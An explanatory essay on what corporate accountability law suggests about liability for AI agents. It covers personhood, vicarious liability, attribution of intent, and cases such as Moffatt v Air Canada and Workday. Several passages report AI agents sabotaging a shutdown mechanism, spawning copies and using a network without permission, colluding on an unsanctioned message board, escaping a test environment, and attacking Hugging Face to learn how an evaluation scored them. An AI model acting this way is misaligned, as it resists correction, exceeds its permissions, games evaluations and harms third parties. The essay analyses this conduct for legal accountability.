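# What corporate accountability law teaches about holding AI agents responsible

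## Corporations and AI agents: the background

Corporate accountability law determines when a company must answer for harm, what it must pay or give up, and which of the people behind it must answer too. Companies are hard to hold to account because they have no body, act only through others, can exist indefinitely, and cannot be sent to prison. AI agents are AI systems that take actions in the world towards a goal, often without a human approving each step. They share several of these traits, and businesses now give them work that can injure people or commit money. Judges and legislators have dealt with companies for about four centuries, and lawyers who write about AI agents often draw on that experience.

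### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that the vast majority of legal systems recognise two kinds: natural persons, who have the status because they are human, and juridical persons, which have it because a state gave it to them. A juridical person does not have to think or feel. Companies are the usual example, but religious and intergovernmental bodies can also qualify, and so have temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador.

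Legal personality is a bundle of separate powers and duties that differs from person to person. A child can own a house but cannot make certain contracts. A company can own a house and sue the builder, but it cannot marry, an example the legal historian F. W. Maitland used when he called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Roman law separated these powers even further. A slave was property and had no legal personality, yet a slave with a *peculium*, a fund the master let the slave manage, could do business as more than the master's mouthpiece.

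A legislature can therefore grant the powers of a legal person separately. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert argues that states mostly created new legal persons to meet a practical need of government, and seldom because the new person had any moral standing. He proposes a similarly practical approach to AI, with a limited legal status in particular high-stakes fields, such as financial services or medical diagnostics, and humans ultimately accountable. Whether or not that is a good idea, the question of AI personhood needs to be broken down into which powers an AI would get and which duties would come with them.

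The question can be answered without agreement on what a company is. Chesterman sets out the main theories. One treats a company as shorthand for the people who agreed to act together, another as an artificial being that exists because the state chose to create it, and a third as something that acquires interests and an identity of its own. As Chesterman recalls, the philosopher John Dewey remarked a century ago that courts and legislators "do their work without such agreement", and that theory had more than once hindered them.

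### Four features of the company

The modern company combines four features that people tend to treat as one. Suppose Ann and Ben each put £10,000 into a company that runs a bakery.

The company appears in court under its own name. An unpaid flour merchant sues the bakery company, not Ann or Ben.

The company's assets are separate from its owners' assets. If Ann runs up gambling debts, her creditors can go after her shares, but not the company's ovens.

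The owners have limited liability, which means they can generally lose only what they put in. If the bakery poisons a wedding party and owes the guests £1 million, Ann and Ben lose their £20,000, and the guests may not be paid in full. Courts occasionally set this rule aside.

The company also outlasts its members. When Ben dies, his shares go to his heirs, and the bakery's lease, debts and lawsuits continue as before.

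Separate assets and limited liability are the most important pair to distinguish, because they work in opposite directions. Separate assets protect the business from the owners' creditors, while limited liability protects the owners from the business's creditors. A legislature could therefore require a ring-fenced fund to pay claims against an AI agent and still hold the agent's owner liable for anything the fund did not cover.

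English law acquired the features gradually. In the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612), Thomas Sutton's heirs tried to recover the fortune he had left to a charity, arguing that it had not been properly incorporated. The court ruled against them, and Sir Edward Coke's report of the case described a corporation as "invisible, immortal", a thing that exists only in the eyes of the law. The state granted incorporation at the time and, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2022), expected a public purpose in return. The great trading companies held charters of this kind. In 1657 the board of one of them, the English East India Company, received instructions to act in the interests of the company's permanent capital fund rather than simply do as the shareholders told it. Watson, in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, dates companies' long drift away from their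 shareholders to this step. In the nineteenth century Britain and the United States passed general incorporation laws, which let founders form a company by registering it, without a charter of their own. According to Davoudi, McKenna and Olegario, the formal link between incorporation and social purpose broke at this point. Britain allowed incorporation by registration in 1844 but did not add general limited liability until 1855, so ordinary registered companies existed for eleven years without it. In 1897 the House of Lords confirmed, in *Salomon v Salomon*, that a registered company is a person separate from its members.

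### Kinds of liability

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a breach. It is civil when the injured party sues, usually for money. For example, a neighbour whose well a factory has polluted with solvent might claim the cost of clean water. Liability is criminal when the state prosecutes to punish, for example by charging the factory's owner with knowingly dumping the solvent. One event can lead to both kinds of case. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness.

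Kinds of liability also differ in what the claimant has to prove. Fault-based liability requires proof that the defendant acted badly, as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. Strict liability, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) broadly describes as liability for an action regardless of fault, requires no such proof. The owner of an escaped tiger, for example, pays for the injuries it causes however good the cage was. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. A parcel firm pays when its driver carelessly knocks someone down on the delivery round, even if the firm chose and trained the driver well.

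An employer is vicariously liable for a driver only if the driver did something wrong. This requirement is easy to overlook when the driver is a human employee, but it becomes a problem when the driver is software, because it is not obvious that software can commit a legal wrong. Strict liability would avoid this problem, but Blycha and colleagues consider it still an open question whether the law should impose it on those who deploy AI agents.

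### "No soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked"

Writers usually credit Edward Thurlow with the best-known remark on corporate accountability, that no one can expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has "no soul to be ...". Thurlow was Lord Chancellor, the head of the English judiciary, for most of the period from 1778 to 1792.

The attribution to Thurlow, who died in 1806, is weak. *No body to incarcerate* (2025), a blog post, traces the quotation through its citations as far back as an anthology that John Poynder published in 1844. Poynder's wording is different, saying that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned", and therefore do as they like. He marked the entry "Miscellaneous". According to his preface, he used that label both for things he half remembered from his reading and could no longer trace, and for material that was new in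 print. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations — No Soul to Damn, No Body to Kick* (2022) gives a still later source for the familiar wording, Archibald Alison's *History of Europe* of 1852.

The saying later picked up additions. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), a much-cited article on corporate punishment by the law professor John Coffee, takes its title from the saying and has Thurlow add in a whisper that, by God, a corporation ought to have both. Coffee relied on a dictionary of quotations for this addition. The blog post reports that a later edition credits the line only to "an unnamed Western judge", who had complained that a corporation has no pants to kick. A 2004 documentary film includes another version, with "no body to incarcerate". Thurlow may well have said something of the sort, since Poynder was an adult while Thurlow was still alive. But neither search found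 a record from Thurlow's lifetime, so the saying should only be described as "attributed to" him.

Half of the joke is much older than Thurlow. Coke's report of 1612 states that corporations cannot commit treason or be outlawed or excommunicated, "for they have no souls". He was listing things that a court could not do with a party that could neither swear an oath nor appear in person. By the time of the essayist William Hazlitt, who died in 1830, the idea had become a proverb. The Standard Ebooks text of his essay *On Corporate Bodies* opens with "Corporate bodies have no soul", already in quotation marks. Hazlitt's explanation was that each member takes a share of the benefit and blames the rest, so nobody's private conscience has any effect.

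The saying contains two complaints. A corporation has no soul, so nothing inside it holds it back, which is a reason to reform how it makes decisions. It also has no body to punish in the usual ways, which is a reason to invent other punishments. Coffee worked mainly on the second problem. He concluded that a sensible system has to punish the firm as well as the individual who made the decision, and he examined bad publicity and court-ordered probation as possible penalties.

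### What AI agents do in late 2026

AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also make trades and negotiate contracts for the people and firms that use them. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna runs a small shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026 as an experiment to see how much of a retail business AI can manage alone. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

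Such a system usually involves three parties. The developer trains the underlying AI model. The deployer puts an agent built on that model into use. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and is often also the deployer.

The word "agent" can mislead because it has different meanings in law and computing. In law, an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and somebody else, as an estate agent or a company's buyer may do. In computing, an agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. Blycha and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the system to be a person or to have any legal authority. Luna may choose a new shop assistant, but the assistant's employer has to be a human or a company.

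Blycha and colleagues report that no legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person. The nearest thing to an exception is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs its affairs partly through software on a blockchain. Wyoming has let these groups register as limited liability companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a law for them in 2022, but in both places the legal status belongs to the organisation, not to any autonomous system inside it. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt. He has little doubt that states could make AI systems legal persons, but he thinks that nothing obliges them to and that for now they should not. In Delaware, a draft bill that would let AI agents manage a new type of company had not reached the legislature by mid-November 2026.

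For now, an AI agent cannot be sued, so a person harmed by one must claim against a human or a company. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) called this a "remarkable" submission and held the airline responsible. California likewise sued OpenAI, not its agents, in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks that involved those agents, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested the models without adequate safeguards.

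It is much less clear which human or company has to pay. Under electronic commerce statutes, software can already conclude contracts for its user, and Chesterman likens an algorithm's error to the slip of a pen, which binds the writer. That seems right for a program that does what its user set it to do, but it is harder to apply to an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Blycha and colleagues report that the developer Anthropic, in the papers for its public share offering, told investors it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or the deploying business. Anthropic added that it might face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there is no agreed standard for checking what the customer authorised or for deciding who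 is liable when something goes wrong.

Legislators and courts have faced versions of these problems with companies. They have fined companies, prosecuted their managers, required companies to hold capital or insurance, put monitors inside them and shut them out of markets. Some of these tools changed how companies behave, and others had little effect. Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies, so the reasons each tool worked or failed matter for AI agents. A tool that worked only because people inside a company were afraid may have no effect on a machine.

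## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Some writers do more than draw lessons from company law. They argue that because the law holds companies responsible, it can hold AI agents responsible too. The argument runs:

1. Companies are not human beings.
2. The law holds companies responsible anyway, for practical reasons.
3. AI agents share the features that make this possible and useful.
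4. The law can therefore hold AI agents responsible.

*Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) collects several versions of the comparison. In a modest version from 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum observed that the problem of punishing something non-human is not unique to AI, since companies already face criminal liability. Gabriel Hallevy went further in 2013. He thought it would be unreasonable to accept companies as criminals but not AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better than companies, which are abstractions. Peter Asaro was more cautious in his 2011 chapter "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn", whose title adapts the Thurlow saying to robots. He found important similarities and differences between robots and companies, and wrote that judging how fruitful the analogy is would take a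 great deal of work.

The conclusion is almost trivially true if "can" means only that a legislature has the power. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that courts have convicted pigs, rats and flies, and concede that companies provide a legal precedent. Legislatures can also refuse, as Idaho and Utah have done by passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The more interesting claim is that holding AI agents responsible would do some of the good that corporate accountability does. Whether that is true depends on how the law gets its results with companies.

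### Companies are not human, but they consist of humans

A company consists of people and can act only through them. People also design and start an AI agent, but after that it can act without them. Chesterman rejects the analogy largely for this reason. He argues that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it.

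The philosopher Christian List defends the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He starts from group agency, the idea that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. An agent, on his definition, has something like beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain firms' behaviour in these terms, and List argues that if a good explanation has to treat the firm as an agent, there is provisional reason to think it is one.

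A company's judgement can differ from that of everyone in it. Suppose a bakery's three directors agree to sell a new loaf only if the flour is clean, the oven is hot enough and the label is correct. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions. They vote on each condition separately and each passes by two votes to one, so the company judges the loaf fit to sell, even though every director privately believes it is not. List suggests that a company is in effect an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

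Even so, he accepts that members make up a company, whereas designers and operators only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. He compares them to the parents of an adult, who helped form that person but do not normally answer for the person's actions.

A threat against a company reaches people who can change what it does and who can be shamed, sued or sometimes jailed. Bhargava and Velasquez contrast this with a mortgage system built by a racist programmer. The system would go on rejecting the same applicants even if the programmer gave up those beliefs, whereas the members of a racist organisation would start to remove its racist policies if they all gave up theirs. The example slightly overstates the difference, because organisations can leave bad policies in place for years and a developer can retrain or withdraw a model. But the person who has to correct an AI agent is not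 part of it.

Bhargava and Velasquez also say that AI agents are not made up of other agents. That was a fair description in 2019, but it no longer is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. These sub-agents resemble a company's staff, but they have no salaries, reputations or liberty to lose.

The people inside a company can also be a reason not to blame the company itself. Bhargava and Velasquez compare a company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired. The company could not have refused to do what its members made it do, so it nearly always has an excuse. An autonomous AI agent would not have that particular excuse. They conclude that anyone who thinks AI agents can be morally responsible would do better to argue for it directly than to argue from the case of companies.

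### Practical reasons for holding companies responsible

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to show why companies themselves should be held responsible for harm. List calls the shortfall a responsibility gap, adapting a definition by Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that can act but isn't treated as responsible does harm, no one else is fully responsible for that harm, and a normal person who did the same thing would have been responsible.

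Pettit gives two further reasons. If companies were never held responsible for harm, people could set them up to do damage for which no individual was fully to blame. Holding a company responsible also gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on the board and the managers.

Bhargava and Velasquez reject all three. They argue that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to bear. People who set up a company to do harm are already to blame for setting it up. Collective punishment may well make shareholders more watchful, but it is unfair to those who did nothing, and an AI agent has no members who could be made more watchful.

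They are writing about moral responsibility, but the law also has other aims, such as compensation. A drowned passenger's family can have a good claim for damages whether or not blame comes in fixed quantities. The point about shareholders still applies to the law, because it concerns how liability works. Liability changes a company's behaviour when someone in or behind the company has something to lose and the power to change that behaviour. For an AI agent, those people are its developer, deployer and owner, and the law can hold them liable without making the agent itself responsible.

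The common objection that punishing a company harms innocent people looks weaker for AI. A heavy fine on a company can put its cleaners out of work, though they had no part in the wrong. Bhargava and Velasquez say this cannot happen with an AI agent, because it is not a group of people. But innocent people can depend on an agent without being part of it. If a court shut down Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, the shop's human staff might lose their jobs.

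### What AI agents share with companies

AI agents can also produce responsibility gaps. List notes that a medical system may injure a patient even if its designer, owner and operator were all careful. He holds that people answer for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and he applies the same three roles to companies. These shares of responsibility need not add up to what a human would have borne for the same act.

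A gap does not prove that the AI can fill it. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and that does not make the hurricane responsible. List therefore sets three conditions for bearing responsibility:

- the entity can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements;
- it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it;
- it has control over what it chooses.

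List thinks that well-organised companies can meet these conditions, partly through their compliance departments and ethics committees. An outsider can challenge such a company with reasons and get a reasoned reply. In 2021 he thought that existing AI systems might not yet meet the conditions, but he saw no barrier in principle to their doing so.

AI agents now give fluent reasons for what they do, so they seem closer to meeting the first condition than they did then. But it is hard to tell whether those reasons produced the action. Arbel and colleagues warn that researchers still cannot read a model's goals from its internal workings and have to infer them from behaviour, which can mislead. Companies also give false reasons, but an investigator can question their employees and read their emails.

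List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility itself or legal representatives take full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only where there are separate grounds for holding the group that takes it on responsible. If so, most of the accountability comes from ordinary company liability, and it is unclear what the AI's own responsibility adds.

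An AI agent also has no money, which is what matters most to an injured person. Chesterman observes that if a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which would own nothing. *Of, For, and By the People*, by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, reviews earlier legal fictions of personhood, some of which led to abuse or incoherence. It concludes that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" to account outweighs the highly uncertain moral interests that legal personhood might protect.

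These objections are strongest against giving AI agents all of a company's powers. The law professor Carla Reyes suggests a much smaller set for businesses run almost entirely by software. They might be open to lawsuits and able to buy insurance, but have no other rights. This would help an injured pedestrian if the insurance covered the injury. Otherwise, the pedestrian would be suing a defendant that couldn't pay, like Chesterman's penniless car.

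### The counting problem

Someone who wants to sue a company can usually find it in a register under one name, whoever its members are. It is much less clear what counts as one AI agent. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) asked whether the legal subject would be one running copy of a program or all its copies together, as copyright law might suggest. He thought that treating AI systems as fictitious persons, like companies, did not really solve the liability problem.

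Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, queries another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to test the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The logs contain the name of a version of the assistant that nobody recognises, and the main systems report that they followed the user's instructions.

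Even counting the AI actors that took part is hard. The seventeen copies started out the same, but each then had its own task and memory. Models from different companies can work together so closely that they act as one. An agent can also change completely as its developer updates its instructions and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If someone copies an agent halfway through a job, the two resulting agents may have an equal claim to be the original. Some instances last only for one small task, while others may run for years.

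Companies can also make themselves hard to trace, for example by creating layers of subsidiaries. But that takes paperwork, and starting a new copy of an AI agent takes almost none. Arbel and colleagues say that copying an agent is millions of times easier than setting up a company, which is a figure of speech, but the difference is clearly large.

They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI's act to the human principal behind it. Banks similarly check their customers' identities so that investigators can trace suspicious payments to a person. A court needs thin identity before it can consider whether someone was negligent, and a licensing authority needs it to find out who is behind an unlicensed agent.

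Thick identity establishes which AI actor caused a harm. It sorts models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose goals led to the harm. Arbel and colleagues show why this matters with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, so Betty has no reason to behave if she does not care what happens to Anna. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own savings before a court can seize them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and it would face the same choice with copies of an AI.

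Experimental evidence on how AI models treat their own copies is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the added wording mentioned both the lack of other copies and a permanent end, so the result could have another explanation.

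It is disputed whether the law needs thick identity at all. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and thin identity is enough for that. Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew about the attack in advance and could have prevented it simply by not carrying it out. They think AI agents will often be in the same position, and propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity.

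The comparison with the employee assumes that legal penalties would influence an AI agent, which is a separate question. It also leaves out strict liability, which gives a deployer a reason to choose safer agents or use fewer, even if nobody identifies the copy at fault. The case for thick identity is strongest where the people behind an agent cannot prevent the harm at a reasonable cost and society still wants the agent to operate.

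### Who broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the case shows how hard it can be to count wrongdoers. In August METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. The wrongdoer could be each agent, the group, the underlying model or OpenAI.

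Blaming each agent separately would spare those that took no part. If all 700 attackers were among the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 500 agents communicated without joining the attack. But a court would have to establish what each of the 700 did, and these defendants would own nothing and might no longer be running.

The 700 acted together, but on List's account that does not make them a group agent. Workers on strike also act together, but each remains a separate agent. A group agent needs enough organisation for the group itself to have goals and act on them, but a shared message board does not establish that.

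The motive also does not settle whether the agents count as one actor or many, because an interest in how the scoring worked is consistent with both. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between wanting something to happen and wanting to be the one who achieves it. If each agent wanted a good score for itself, the agents would resemble 700 students cheating in the same exam, but if they did not care which of them scored well, they would be closer to a single actor.

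A flaw in the underlying AI model might explain why so many agents behaved alike, since it can appear in every agent built on that model. In that case, deleting the 700 agents would not remove the problem, because the next 700 would have the same flaw. But blaming the model would also mean blaming copies that had done nothing wrong. It seems more sensible to treat the flaw as a product defect and require the developer to fix the model or withdraw it.

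That leaves OpenAI, which has a registered name, money, officers and control over its own evaluations, and which California has sued. Thin identity was easy to establish because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the principal. It would have been much harder if the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different customers, or had run on models that anyone can download and modify. Even here, engineers cannot tell from the company's name which agents to stop or whether the fault lies in the model, so they may need something like thick identity when the court does not.

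### Likenesses and differences by legal tool

| | Companies and AI agents compared | Legal tool affected |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Neither can serve a prison sentence. | Punishment |
| Likeness | Both can act in ways that no single person chose. | Attribution of acts and intent |
| Likeness | Both can cause harm for which no individual is fully to blame. | Strict and vicarious liability |
| Difference | A company acts through people who have money, reputations and liberty to lose. An AI agent can act without them. | Officer liability and compliance programmes |
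| Difference | A company can own property. An AI agent owns nothing unless the law changes. | Damages, capital and insurance |
| Difference | A company has one registered name. An AI agent can multiply, merge with others or disappear. | Debarment and loss of licence |
| Difference | A company's bad practices belong mainly to that company. A shared defect appears in every agent built on the model. | Activity bans and product withdrawal |

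## Whose act and whose intent: attributing wrongs to a firm

A company can act only through others, so courts need a rule for deciding whose acts count as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution. In most civil cases, attributing the act is enough. For most serious crimes, the court must also attribute a guilty mind, which is harder, especially when software performed the act.

### The employer's liability for employees

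In early modern England a master was generally liable for a servant's wrong only if he had ordered or approved it. Sir John Holt, chief justice from 1689 to 1710, helped change that. In *Hern v Nichols* he held a merchant liable because the merchant's agent abroad had cheated a buyer of silk, even though the merchant knew nothing about it. Holt reasoned that somebody had to bear the loss, and that it was fairer for it to fall on the man who had trusted the cheat than on a stranger.

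An employer is now vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, a doctrine American lawyers call *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart had knocked down a pedestrian. The judge said the driver's master was liable if the driver had taken a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". The line is still hard to draw. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol-station attendant's attack on a customer. In 2020 it held the company not liable for an auditor's leak of the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta.

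Employer liability became more important as businesses grew. A passenger hurt in a railway accident could seldom show that a director had been careless, but could often show that a signalman had. Unlike the signalman, the company could pay. It had also chosen and trained him, and it could spread the cost of accidents over everyone who bought a ticket.

These reasons also apply to a firm that uses an AI agent, but the rule does not quite fit, because an AI agent is not an employee. The related law of agency has a similar difficulty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that "another person" will act on their behalf. They prefer to use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against, for example by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces it uses to place orders. That should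 prevent some harms, but it does not determine who pays for those that still occur.

It is also unclear what would count as a frolic for an AI agent, since it has no personal errands to run. A deployer might argue that an agent that broke its instructions had stopped doing its job. The Hugging Face agents' apparent interest in their own scoring, for example, was of no use to OpenAI. But they were working on a task that OpenAI had set, and an employee who cheats in a test that the employer ordered is not obviously on a frolic. It seems better to say that the agents were still doing their job, since whatever aims they had came from their training and their task.

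### Reaching the firm behind an AI

So far, courts and legislatures have mostly avoided the question of whether software can commit a wrong. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that travellers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the discount after travel. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies, and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

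The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the false statement was the airline's own and vicarious liability was not needed. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of the site over another. The decision does not bind other courts. The case was also easy in one respect, because a company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions has plainly chosen to communicate through it. That kind of choice is missing when a company's agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

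The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday (the company, not its software) had acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over to Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which their own staff used to do.

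The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants over forty join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the court again refused to dismiss claims in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge pushed back at a hearing on Workday's "odd" argument that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it.

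On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

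Workday's argument would attribute the decisions to the employers. An employer might reply that the software made them, and a rejected applicant could end up with nobody to sue. Connecticut has partly blocked that reply. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers there cannot use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

California has a broader rule for civil cases. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The legislature passed it in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

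AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted by itself, but it does not create a new ground for suing. An injured person usually still has to show that the defendant was careless, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. The foreseeability defence could matter a great deal, because a developer can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. When the agent is unpredictable, that argument is close to the one AB 316 bars.

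California's own lawsuit against OpenAI goes to some lengths to meet that argument. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and alleges that it was entirely foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI:

- knew that the models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably;
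- deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had escaped the test environment;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety.

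California is suing over OpenAI's own decisions, so its case does not depend on what the agents intended. It is suing under a law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with the rights of the public. It wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI has replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major developer has identified.

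### How companies became capable of crime

English judges long held that a corporation could not commit a crime. According to a report of about 1701, Holt ruled that prosecutors could not indict a corporation, although they could indict its members. William Blackstone repeated the point in his *Commentaries* in the 1760s. A corporation had no mind to form an intent and no body to bring before a criminal court. Its charter also gave it no power to commit crimes, so lawyers could say that a crime was never the corporation's act.

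The railways made this view hard to maintain. In 1842 the Court of Queen's Bench allowed prosecutors to indict the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway for failing to build crossings to connect land that its line had divided. Four years later the Great North of England Railway, accused of unlawfully cutting through and obstructing a road, argued that a company could be guilty of failing to act but not of acting. Lord Denman, the chief justice, thought this absurd because it would make a company punishable for not building a bridge but not for building one in the wrong place.

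Denman also considered whether prosecuting the individuals would be enough. He observed that the public knew nothing of the people who had voted for the work, and that the labourers who carried it out were generally too poor to pay for the damage. AI agents could not pay either, because they own nothing. But neither railway case required a guilty mind, and Denman did not extend corporate liability to crimes such as treason, perjury and violence, which he thought came from a "corrupted mind" that a corporation did not have.

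In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the United States Supreme Court allowed an agent's criminal purpose to be attributed to the company. Congress had banned railways from secretly giving favoured customers a discount. New York Central's traffic managers had paid such rebates on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit, and the trial court fined the company $108,000. The company objected that the fine punished its innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Civil law already attributed an agent's acts to the company, and the court saw attributing criminal purpose as only one step further. It reasoned that companies now did most of the country's business, and that immunity would leave the government with no effective way to stop certain abuses.

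The statute in that case expressly attributed employees' acts to the railway. Lower federal courts later applied the same rule to crimes whose statutes did not mention attribution, and it is now the general rule in federal law.

### Five tests for a company's guilty mind

Legal systems disagree about whose state of mind should count as the company's.

In American federal law, a company is guilty if any employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local fund for attracting conventions. The threat broke both competition law and company policy. The court upheld the company's conviction even though the manager had twice told the agent not to do it.

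**The directing mind.** English judges were much more restrictive. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer full price, because the manager had not noticed that the discounted packs had run out. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and Tesco itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords accepted that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person". Only those who directed the company, such as the board, the managing director and anyone to whom the board had fully delegated its powers, could count as the company itself.

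This test favours large companies. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the case in 1990 because they could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. The first successful prosecution of a company for manslaughter in England came in 1994, after four teenagers had drowned on a canoeing trip, and it was against a tiny company run by its managing director.

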